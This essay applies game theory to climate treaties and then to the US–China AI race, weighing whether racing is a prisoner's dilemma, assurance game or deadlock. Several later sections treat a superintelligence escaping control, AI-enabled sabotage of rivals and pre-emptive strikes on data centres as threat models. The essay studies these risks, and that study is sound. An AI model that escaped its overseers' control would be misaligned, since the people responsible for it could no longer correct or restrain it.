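In theory, any number of sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening never to cooperate again after a single defection. Barrett objects that governments can renegotiate. After a violation, they would punish only if that left them better off than carrying on.

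Suppose all 100 countries are abating and one gains 1.5 by cheating for a year. Under the treaty, the other 99 must then stop abating for a year while the cheat makes amends by abating alone. Each of the 99 would get 1 that year, compared with 97.5 if they forgave the cheat and all 100 kept abating. They would therefore forgive the cheat, which could have predicted this before cheating.

In a world of three countries, the two that had been cheated would each get 1 by punishing and 0.5 by forgiving, so the threat to punish would be believable. With four countries, punishing would give 1 and forgiving 1.5, so the threat would not be believable, and the limit is again three countries.

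A milder punishment does not solve the problem. If only two countries stopped abating for a year, the cheat would lose 2, more than the 1.5 it gained by cheating. But the other 97 countries would also lose 2 each, or 194 in total, so they would rather overlook the violation. Barrett shows that changing the number of punishers does not help.

Retaliation works better in trade, as Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) explain in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*. A trade agreement among many countries is in effect a set of agreements between pairs of them. If Brazil raises its tariffs on Japanese goods, Japan can raise its tariffs on Brazilian goods without raising them on anyone else's. A country cannot withhold its emissions cuts from just one other country.

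Arms control negotiators worry a great deal about cheating, but climate treaties also have trouble attracting members. International law requires states to keep the treaties they have joined, and they mostly do, but it does not require them to join. The treaty in the first example had only three members even though Barrett assumed perfect compliance, so better inspections would not have made it any larger. Participation was also a problem for the Kyoto Protocol. The United States played a large part in designing it but never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011.

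### Climate clubs

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed penalizing countries that stay out of a climate club. Members would agree to a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions, which they could reach through a tax or a market in permits. They would charge a uniform tariff of perhaps 2 percent on all imports from non-members.

In the ordinary climate game, "the punishments punish the punishers", as Nordhaus put it. But a tariff can be aimed at one country, and a small tariff can benefit the country that charges it, partly because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers. Club members would therefore have a reason to carry out the threat.

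One of his examples, with a target price of $25 a tonne, shows how much difference this could make. All the high-income countries except the United States have joined, and the United States has to decide whether to join. The figures are in billions of dollars a year and assume a US economy the size it was in 2011.

| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
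| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| **Total without a tariff** | **−1.2** | **7.0** |
| Effect of a 4 percent tariff | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| **Total with the tariff** | **35.5** | **−8.6** |

Without a tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion better off staying out, since it still gets most of the benefit of other countries' cuts. With the tariff, it is $44.1 billion better off joining.

Nordhaus simulated the decisions of 15 countries and regions under four carbon prices and eleven tariffs, from 0 to 10 percent. No region joined when the tariff was zero. When he started the simulation with the original members of the Kyoto Protocol and no tariff, that coalition fell apart as well. With a tariff, the results depended on how much the club demanded:

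| Target carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if every region joins | Tariff needed |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9 percent | 2 to 3 percent |
| $25 | 18 percent | 2 to 3 percent |
| $50 | 36 percent | 5 percent, for over 90 percent of the possible gains |
| $100 | 72 percent | Even 10 percent did not bring in every region |

The club fails at $100 because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, while the cost of facing a tariff stays the same. At that price most regions would rather pay the tariff, and a club with few members has little trade to withhold. Across all combinations with a tariff, the European Union joined in 83 percent of cases, the United States in 70 percent, China in 63 percent and South Africa, whose economy emits a lot of carbon for its size, in 45 percent.

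*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* also finds that clubs could cut emissions substantially. It estimates that a club could deliver between 33 and 68 percent of the ideal reduction, depending on whether the European Union founded it alone, with the United States, or with the United States and China. Border taxes based on the carbon content of imports would deliver only 3.4 percent of it. Such taxes miss most emissions because much of what causes them never crosses a border. The United States, for instance, exports less than 1 percent of the electricity it generates.

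These simulations leave open how outsiders would respond. Nordhaus assumes that all countries would first amend international trade law to prohibit retaliation against the club's tariffs. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that governments would comply, since a country facing a new tariff usually gains by imposing one of its own. If outsiders do retaliate, joining the club is either still a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In the assurance game, a country should join only if it expects more than half of the others to join.

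Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in the laboratory with groups of five students, who could vote to link a public good to a second game that represented trade. In one version, trade was worth a lot, and a player did better by contributing if at least three of the other four did. When a single vote was enough to create the link, 19 of the 20 groups tried linking and 15 of those coordinated very successfully. In the other version, trade was worth less, and a player did better by contributing only if all four others did. All 20 groups tried linking, but fewer than half succeeded.

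A different voting rule improved the results. The link took effect only if enough players voted for it, and those players then had to contribute, so a player could vote in favour without the risk of contributing alone. Under this rule, three-quarters of the groups in the harder version set up the link, and they coordinated successfully.

The best-known treaty of this kind is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. It bans trade in ozone-depleting chemicals between members and non-members, and nearly every country has joined. But the payoffs were also unusually favourable. According to Barrett, a ban was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country had followed. Those countries were in a harmony game, and the treaty mainly had to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to countries outside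 it. The Kyoto Protocol had no trade penalty and far less favourable payoffs.

### Whether free riding explains the record

Everything so far assumes that governments do too little about climate change because they leave the cost to other countries. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, dispute this. They reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with elites, and concluded that the evidence for free riding is weak for such an influential theory. In their view, the main conflict is over who gains and who loses within each country. A carbon tax hurts coal miners and steelmakers and helps companies that build wind turbines, and policy depends on which side is stronger.

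Aklin and Mildenberger tested two predictions from the theory of collective action. If free riding is the main obstacle to climate cooperation, governments should adjust their policies to what other governments do, and they should do little unless a treaty restrains free riders. They found that the record of national climate policies supported neither prediction.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that the standard models don't imply either prediction, so the tests cannot show whether free riding matters. The models described above support this. In Barrett's example, an outsider loses 1.5 by abating whether none or all of the others abate, so it has no reason to respond to their choices.

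The models also allow for some action by free riders without a treaty. In Nordhaus's basic model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to its share of the world economy multiplied by the worldwide damage from a tonne of emissions. If that damage is $25, a country with a tenth of the world economy charges $2.50, whatever other countries do. Nordhaus applied the formula to the actual sizes of countries and found that the average carbon price without cooperation would be about 12 percent of the efficient one.

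Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) replied in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* that the evidence is still missing. Kennard and Schnakenberg have the better argument on the two tests, because a result counts against a theory only if the theory predicts a different one. This means only that the record is compatible with free riding, not that free riding explains it.

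A more informative test would compare what each government does with what its own country stands to gain. If governments regularly did far more than national self-interest justified, free riding would explain little. If they did far less, domestic opposition would have to be part of the explanation. But nobody has good estimates of these national gains. Nordhaus found the estimates so poor that he assumed each country's damage was proportional to the size of its economy.

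Survey evidence gives some support to the sceptics. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, by Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, reports three experiments in ten countries with large emissions, which tested whether one government's pledge increased public support abroad for ambitious policies. Unconditional pledges did, but promises to act if others acted had no such effect, although international cooperation is supposed to depend on such promises. The experiments measured public opinion rather than government policy, however, and negotiators may care about conditions that voters ignore.

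The two explanations can both be true. Domestic politics affects how a government counts its costs and benefits. A government that depends on votes from coal regions may treat a unit of abatement as costing 5 instead of 2.5, and still be tempted to leave abatement to other countries. The remedies differ, though, because tariffs on outsiders address free riding and compensation for miners addresses domestic opposition.

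The dispute affects how relevant the climate precedent Aschenbrenner cited is to AI. If conflicts inside countries explain why climate treaties achieved little, those treaties are weak evidence about whether rival governments can restrain each other.

### How a known threshold changes the game

In Barrett's example, every unit of abatement is worth the same. If a catastrophe lies beyond a known point, the game can become an assurance game. Suppose, with the same 100 countries, that a disaster costing each of them 50 will happen unless all of them abate. If all do, each gets 97.5 as before. A country that refuses while the other 99 abate gets 99 − 50, or 49, so it does better to abate. If nobody else abates, the disaster will happen anyway, and a country that abates alone gets −51.5 instead of the −50 it would get by refusing.

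The formula for required confidence gives 3 percent here, so a country should abate if it sees at least a 3 percent chance that all 99 others will. Even this low threshold requires each of the others to be about 96.5 percent likely to abate, assuming they are all equally likely to do so and decide independently.

A lower threshold creates a different difficulty, because governments would have to agree on how to share the work even if all of them wanted it done. If 60 units were enough to prevent the disaster, any 60 countries could provide them, and each country would prefer to be among the 40 that did not. Nordhaus noted that many combinations of effort could keep the world below a catastrophic threshold. Such a combination might survive the departure of any single country but break down if several changed course together.

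Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) studied this kind of problem in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*. They gave students in groups of six €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group collected €120 by the end, an average of €20 each, everybody kept the money they had left. If the group fell short, its members faced a known risk of losing all of that money.

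| Risk of losing everything if the group falls short | Expected money left after paying nothing in a failed group | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50 percent | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10 percent | €36 | 0 of 10 |

A student who paid a fair share in a successful group was certain to keep €20. When the risk of loss was 10 percent, paying nothing was the better choice, and every group failed. At 90 percent, all six members were much better off if the group succeeded, but half the groups still missed the target. The prospect of a large shared loss gave people a reason to cooperate without giving them enough confidence in each other.

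*Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment on what happens when players don't know where the threshold is. Students played in groups of ten. Each student had 20 chips, ten of which cost €0.10 each to contribute and ten €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. The players could propose a common target and announce how much they would give, but these proposals and pledges were not binding.

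A fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. A player who gave nothing while the others gave their shares would save that €6 but lose €15.75, so this was an assurance game. Most groups reached the threshold. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which could be from €10 to €20, did little to reduce cooperation.

When the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, the assurance game became a prisoner's dilemma again and cooperation collapsed. Within that range, one more chip reduced the risk of losing €15 by only one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the player who gave it. With the usual €0.05, that player got back €0.20 for a chip that cost €1, while the group as a whole gained €2.

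The same calculation shows how precisely the players must know the threshold. If it lies somewhere between 145 and 155, a chip reduces the risk by ten percentage points and returns €1.55, so an expensive chip is worth buying. If the range is 140 to 160, the chip returns only €0.80 and is not worth buying. Expensive chips stop being worthwhile once the range is wider than about 16 chips. In *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the uncertainty and found that behaviour differed sharply on either side of such a dividing line. Groups with a narrow range often avoided the loss, while those with a wide range almost always suffered it.

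The participants were students playing for a few euros, with equal endowments and equal losses, whereas governments differ far more in what they can afford and in the losses they fear. But the 2012 experiment did reproduce one feature of climate diplomacy, because groups that did not know the threshold could agree on a target and then fail to contribute enough to meet it. Barrett and Dannenberg saw this as an explanation for why governments agree on a limit to global warming and then act as if the danger beyond it did not exist.

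## The view that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

The AI race is a prisoner's dilemma only if a state does better by racing both when its rival races (P > S) and when its rival holds back (T > R). The first condition is easier to believe, and it also holds in an assurance game.

Much of the public case for racing supports only the first comparison. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", where the head of Alibaba had just announced a plan for superintelligence and investments of over $53 billion. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites this objection as an example of the argument that racing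 is the dominant strategy. But the objection covers only the case in which America stops and China continues, and doesn't address what America should do if China stopped too. Stronger versions of the argument cover both cases.

### A decisive lead and an easy breakout

Aschenbrenner's version, in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), starts from the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a US-led coalition destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of such progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. A few months might be enough if AI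 systems took over AI research and improved each other quickly.

He also expects a close race, because China can build power stations faster than the United States and can steal American companies' methods or models unless those companies improve their security.

A safety treaty would need two governments that take the danger of AI seriously. Aschenbrenner's central point is that such governments would also understand how much power the winner would gain. Each would be tempted to break out of the treaty and would fear that the other was about to. The temptation corresponds to T > R and the fear to P > S, so he asserts both comparisons that a prisoner's dilemma requires.

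In a note, he explains why nuclear arms control could succeed where an AI treaty would fail. The agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each. A country that secretly built a few hundred more would have gained little, because the other country could still have destroyed it. A world with no nuclear weapons would be far less stable, since the first country to build a few could dominate the rest. An AI agreement resembles this second case if a lead of months is decisive.

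Aschenbrenner's comparison with climate treaties adds less to his case, because much of the difficulty of those treaties comes from the number of countries involved. In Barrett's model, a treaty between only two countries can always be stable. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have this advantage unless one of them could win before the other responded, so Aschenbrenner's case depends on the possibility of such a breakout.

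### Why there may be no retaliation

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who gives a reason to think no response would be possible. A state can build nuclear weapons without using them, and it doesn't use them because its rival would retaliate. Ash argues that for people who fear superintelligence, building it and using it are the same act. A state that holds back has nothing to retaliate with, and by the time it learns that its rival has succeeded, it is too late to start.

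If Ash is right, the AI race lacks the threat of retaliation that turned the use of nuclear weapons into an assurance game. A state that won the race would have nothing to fear from its rival, and could be deterred only by the danger that its own system would escape control.

But states that lose the AI race would still have their nuclear weapons. A government that saw a rival nearing dominance could threaten to use them, and the winner would not be safe until its superintelligence removed that threat. Aschenbrenner thinks it could, with sensors that find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones that sabotage missiles, and factories that make thousands of interceptors for every incoming warhead. LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, treats whether AI could remove the nuclear threat as the most important strategic question about military AI, ahead of who develops it first. In Perry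 World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, would end the nuclear powers' vulnerability to each other.

The doubt matters because Aschenbrenner's argument depends on every step. Superintelligence must produce new weapons quickly, factories must build enough of them, and the weapons must disable nearly every warhead at the first attempt. If one of these steps took several years, the winner would still have a large economic and military advantage, but the loser would have time to threaten, bargain or catch up, and the game would have further rounds.

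### A model of cutting corners

The formal literature on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published as a journal article in 2016. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

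A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works. The number e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The same cut makes disaster more likely by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n. These effects balance at s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, teams choose complete safety.

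With μ set to 1, the model gives these probabilities of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 50 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0 | 56 percent | 42 percent |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 80 percent | 83 percent | 83 percent |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 60 percent | 72 percent | 67 percent |

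More enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous. So does adding teams, except in some cases where skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised that knowing more about capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Information usually reassures states in arms control, where inspectors check whether a state is keeping an agreement, but the teams in this model have no agreement to keep.

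The two-team race with enmity 1 and no knowledge of capabilities has the main features of a prisoner's dilemma. Each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and expects a payoff of 0.25, although each would get 0.5 if both chose complete safety (1). They can't rely on each other to do so, because a team does better by choosing 0.9 than 1 whatever its rival chooses.

The temptation depends on being able to make small cuts in safety. A team that cut straight to a safety level of 0.5 while its rival stayed at 1 could expect a payoff of about 0.44, less than the 0.5 it would get from mutual safety. If the teams had to choose between those two levels, they would be in an assurance game. Roussel and his colleagues limit states to two policies, racing or pausing, and say this change helps their model produce assurance games that the earlier model did not. A prisoner's dilemma is therefore more plausible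 for an agreement with many small ways to cheat than for one that bans a whole class of projects.

### Valuing relative capability

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reach the prisoner's dilemma by another route. They assume that a state cares about its own AI capability and its rival's, and write its security as

U = m_A − ψ·m_B

where m_A is the state's own capability, m_B is its rival's, and ψ is a positive number that measures the rivalry between them. Safety work slows the growth of capability. They justify leaving safety out of the formula by arguing that defeat by a stronger rival is an immediate danger, while a loss of control lies in the future.

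If a state reaches a capability of 10 by racing and 8 by holding back, and ψ is 1.5, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Column holds back | Column races |
|---|---|---|
| **Row holds back** | −4, −4 | −7, −2 |
| **Row races** | −2, −7 | −5, −5 |

Holding back lowers a state's payoff by 2 whatever its rival does. Both states therefore race and get −5, although both would have preferred the −4 they would get if both held back. Catalini and his colleagues conclude that the rivals will reduce safety to the lowest level that still works, and that AI systems will then do more than people can check.

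The formula makes this result almost inevitable, because a state's own capability always counts in its favour and nothing else it does affects its payoff. Slowing down must therefore make it worse off. The model describes how a government would behave if it thought only about relative power, but the formula provides no evidence about whether governments think that way.

### Sabotage and pre-emption

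In the first two models, a team or state can only develop its own systems. In Root's (2026) RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China can also interfere with each other's systems. Root begins with a single prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium.

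Root then adds three complications: "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might make possible, repeated play, and pre-emptive strikes. Each makes the competition worse, even though repeated play can support cooperation in simpler models. Pre-emptive strikes add to the danger because a state that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to attack while it still can. Aschenbrenner also expects strong incentives to disable a rival's computing centres before the rival pulls away.

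Root's model begins as a prisoner's dilemma. Its last version adds risks that accumulate as both countries advance, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems to others. These shared risks could create the conditions for cooperation on non-proliferation.

### What supporters of this view recommend

Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States and its allies should win. He wants them to have a lead of about two years so that they can use some of it for safety, for example by pausing for six months at a critical moment. He thinks a two-month lead would leave no such margin. In his plan, once it was clear that America would win, it would offer China and other adversaries a deal in which they accepted limits on AI in return for a share of its peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference. He compares this to how the United States used its strength to support the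 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

If China shares his belief that a lead of months is decisive, an American effort to gain two years gives it strong reason to race harder, steal more or attack first. His plan works only if the United States can pull ahead despite that response.

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, likewise infers that America must compete and win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) replies that only Washington is promoting such a race. If that is right, Americans who assume that China is determined to race may help to create the rival they fear, as in Plous's perceptual dilemma. But China's not promoting a race would not by itself refute the claim that racing is the dominant strategy, since a state in a prisoner's dilemma also gains by racing against a rival that holds back.

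Others would change the payoffs. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose deterring a bid for sole dominance by threatening to sabotage it, which would lower the temptation payoff. In Root's first model, by contrast, the rivals sabotage each other when cooperation fails.

A third response is to expect only narrow agreements. In Root's final model, two rivals can keep competing with each other while cooperating to keep dangerous systems from everyone else. This would resemble the superpowers' shared interest in non-proliferation, and it would do little to slow the race between the two rivals.

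The same reasoning applies to companies. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments on a slowdown, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies' competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely. Companies in an assurance game would be expected to make public commitments, but companies in a prisoner's dilemma could make them too, since each gains if the others believe them and slow down.

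### What the models assume about the shared loss

Racing is the dominant strategy only if the expected shared loss is small compared with the first-mover prize. Several of the models include this condition.

In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, a disaster is no worse than a rival's success when enmity is at its maximum. They mention that enmity could be higher still, so that a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory, but they don't consider the case where even a team with a hated rival would find a disaster worse than defeat. Suppose that a disaster counts as −1 instead of 0, which puts it as far below a rival's success as a team's own success is above it. Two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's, and that weigh winning against risk, would then choose a safety level of 1. The probability of disaster would fall from 50 percent to zero, although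 the teams would be as hostile as before.

Catalini and his colleagues leave the loss out of the state's payoff. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which compares how people and language models play a simulated race between AI companies, includes a loss but doesn't make it a shared one. In every round, unsafe development advances a company by 1.5 steps and safe development by 1, and the unsafe choice pays more. Unsafe choices also build up a risk that the company will lose all its earnings at the end, while its rivals keep theirs. A model like this can show how people weigh a gamble with their own money, but not how they would weigh a catastrophe that also destroys the winner's rivals.

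Ash does take the shared loss into account, and claims that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%". For a state whose rival holds back, the threshold is that high only if the harm from a catastrophe would be no greater than the benefit of winning. If the harm would be greater, a smaller chance is enough to make restraint the better choice.

Defenders of the prisoner's dilemma view can reply that leaders act on the payoffs they believe they face. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed intolerable. This is a serious possibility that no estimate of the true danger can rule out. But evidence or experience can change what leaders believe, so a dilemma that depends on their beliefs is less permanent than Ash's claim that there is "no pause button" suggests.

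### When there is no dilemma

If leaders on both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, the game is deadlock, and they have no reason to agree to slow down.

Catalini and his colleagues' formula gives this result whenever a state cares more about its own capability than about its rival's (ψ less than 1). With ψ at 0.5 and the same capabilities as before, each state gets 5 if both race and 4 if both hold back. The model is a prisoner's dilemma only when ψ is greater than 1, although Catalini and his colleagues call it one.

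A small shared loss can have the same effect. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that deadlock appears at low levels of risk if the gain from winning is larger than the loss from losing. Suppose the payoff is 10 for winning, −4 for losing and −50 for each side in a catastrophe. If both sides race, they are equally likely to win, and if neither races, both get 0.

| Chance of catastrophe | Racing alone (T) | Neither races (R) | Both race (P) | Holding back alone (S) | Game |
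|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 8.8 | 0 | 1.9 | −4.9 | Deadlock |
| 10 percent | 4.0 | 0 | −2.3 | −8.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |

With these payoffs, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only when the chance of catastrophe is between about 6 and 17 percent. Below that range, both sides would rather race than have both hold back, and above it, neither would want to race if the other held back.

Leaders could have several reasons to prefer mutual racing. They may expect AI to bring new medicines and faster growth whoever builds it first, or be confident that their own side will win. One reader of the post pointed out that a leader might see fast progress as the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely. In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could even aid stability.

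The American Enterprise Institute's objection contains a trace of the same preference. The institute complained that a moratorium would delay innovation as well as give China an advantage, and the delay would be just as long if China also observed the moratorium. Aschenbrenner is not describing deadlock, because he expects a close race to bring the world to the brink of self-destruction, which would make even victory hollow. If better inspections gave enough warning of a breakout, they could in principle help a government that shares his fears, but not one that wants the race to continue.

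## The view that it is an assurance game

Aschenbrenner believes that the winner of the race to build AGI would dominate the world, but also that the race might destroy the winner. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who shares these assumptions should want to avoid the race. Their title alludes to proposals for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first, such as the one a US congressional commission made in 2024.

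The argument uses two assumptions made by advocates of racing, without defending either. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. This would require its abilities to grow too fast for rivals to keep up, and it would have to be able to disable a nuclear power's means of retaliation. The second is that states recognize this advantage and put their own survival first. A state that didn't recognize it would have no reason to race.

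### Why the prize makes the race dangerous

Like Aschenbrenner and Root, Katzke and Futerman expect a state that is falling behind to consider an attack. It might hope to keep the war small by hitting only data centres and chip factories, with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. In a war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, states that had fallen behind regularly went to war.

They consider three ways in which a state could race without provoking an attack. Its rivals might not realize what superintelligence can do, but then they would not be racing. It might hide the project, but rivals would notice its electricity use, construction and chip purchases. Or the rivals might hold off because they expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety. Better security would make it harder for rivals to keep pace by stealing the work, but it would also give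 them more reason to attack.

This answers part of Ash's argument that a state which held back could not retaliate. That state could attack before its rival succeeded, and the prospect of an attack makes racing alone less tempting.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage would make losing control of a superintelligence both worse and more likely, though they take no position on how likely it is overall. A system that could defeat every rival army could also defeat its owner's. To gain such an advantage, it would have to improve very quickly, leaving little time to find new methods of control when the old ones failed.

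Even a system that stayed under control would give a few people overwhelming power at home. A company or a group of officials could use it to end democracy in the United States, even if the country had won the race in democracy's name. This is a weaker reason for restraint than war or loss of control, because the leaders who decide whether to race may expect to share that power.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table prints the column player's payoff first.) With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks the other is more than 1/9 (about 11 percent) likely to do the same. They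 argue that even far from perfect verification could make cooperation possible.

In another, much less encouraging example from their paper, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which would lead either to a loss of control or to Chinese domination. A state that cares only about survival considers these outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. It would stop only if it were more than 90 percent confident that China would not build one. If the danger of a preventive attack raised the chance of ruin from going ahead to 40 percent, it would need only 60 percent confidence to stop.

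### Where the prisoner's dilemma ends

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models how dangerous the race must be to become an assurance game. The winner's payoff is W, the loser's is −W, and a catastrophe reduces each side's payoff by D. The winner loses control of its system with probability q. If both sides race, each has an equal chance of winning, and if neither does, both get 0.

A state that races alone wins with probability 1 − q and causes a catastrophe with probability q. If both race, the chances of winning and losing cancel out, leaving only the expected harm from a catastrophe. The table gives the four payoffs in general and for W = 1 and D = 9.

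| | Payoff | q = 5 percent | q = 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing alone (T)** | (1 − q)W − qD | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| **Neither races (R)** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Both race (P)** | −qD | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| **Holding back alone (S)** | −(1 − q)W − qD | −1.40 | −2.60 |
| **Game** | | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |

In both columns, a state whose rival races does better to race too. P exceeds S by (1 − q)W, which is positive unless a loss of control is certain. The type of game therefore depends on what a state would do if its rival held back. Restraint is then the better choice if T is below 0, that is, if qD > (1 − q)W. Solving for q gives the crossover:

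q > W / (W + D)

With W = 1 and D = 9, the crossover is at 10 percent.

Ash's figure of 50 percent is the crossover when D equals W. If a catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the crossover would be 1 percent. The post treats a ratio of nine as conservative, because in a catastrophe people would lose control of the future and probably die out. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* and the model by Roussel and his colleagues also weigh the benefit of moving first against the perceived risk.

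Some people think the danger is so great that states would not need assurance. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a country that understood the threat would have no incentive to rush ahead and would want to help enforce a ban. That would be harmony, which appears in the post's model only when q is 100 percent, because the model counts only the winner's system.

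The game is more likely to be Harmony if the loser's system can also escape. Suppose both sides finish their systems, and each system has an independent 20 percent chance of escaping. The chance that at least one escapes is 36 percent, so mutual racing yields −3.24, which is worse than the −2.60 from holding back alone. A state would then do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

### Why the fear of losing still matters

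The crossover formula leaves out the harm from losing the race, because a state that races while its rival holds back cannot lose. Such a state weighs only the benefit of winning against the risk of catastrophe. Fear of losing alone therefore cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

But this fear does raise the required confidence, because a state that holds back alone gives its rival the victory. Let L be the cost of losing, which no longer has to equal W. By joining the race, a state turns certain defeat into an even chance of victory, at least when the winner keeps control. P − S is therefore (1 − q)(W + L)/2, which grows with L. R − T is still qD − (1 − q)W. Putting both into the formula for required confidence, again with W = 1 and D = 9, gives these results:

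| Chance of losing control (q) | Losing costs 1 | Losing costs 4 | Losing costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 percent | 81 percent | 92 percent | 96 percent |
| 20 percent | 44 percent | 67 percent | 80 percent |
| 50 percent | 11 percent | 24 percent | 38 percent |

All nine cases are assurance games. But just above the crossover, each side must be almost certain that the other will show restraint, so an agreement that is possible in theory could still be very hard to reach.

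The right-hand column is closest to Katzke and Futerman's assumptions, since they treat domination by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. They also claim that the required confidence falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. This is true if the gap widens because racing becomes more likely to end in catastrophe, but not if it widens because defeat becomes worse. In the middle row, increasing the harm from defeat from 1 to 9 widens the gap from 1.8 to 5, but the required confidence rises from 44 to 80 percent.

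A state can therefore make its rival's restraint more likely by making defeat less frightening. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest that the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. If China believed this, it would need less confidence in American restraint before it held back too. But such a promise is hard to believe, because it concerns what the United States would do once nobody could stop it.

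An article in Lawfare proposes that the two superpowers cooperate to obtain transformative AI at around the same time, which would preserve the balance of power. It argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is. Such cooperation would ease the fear of defeat, but either side could still lose control of its system.

### Martin and Kelly's case for mutual restraint

The law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly first argued for restraint on grounds of precaution. In *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025), they wrote that the American government's plan of July 2025 called for a global arms race. They proposed a binding treaty that would cover only the development of frontier AI and AGI. States resist binding rules more when the rules threaten important interests, and a narrow treaty would not restrict other AI. They justified the need to act with the precautionary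 principle, which holds that uncertainty about the probability of an enormous harm is no excuse for failing to reduce the risk.

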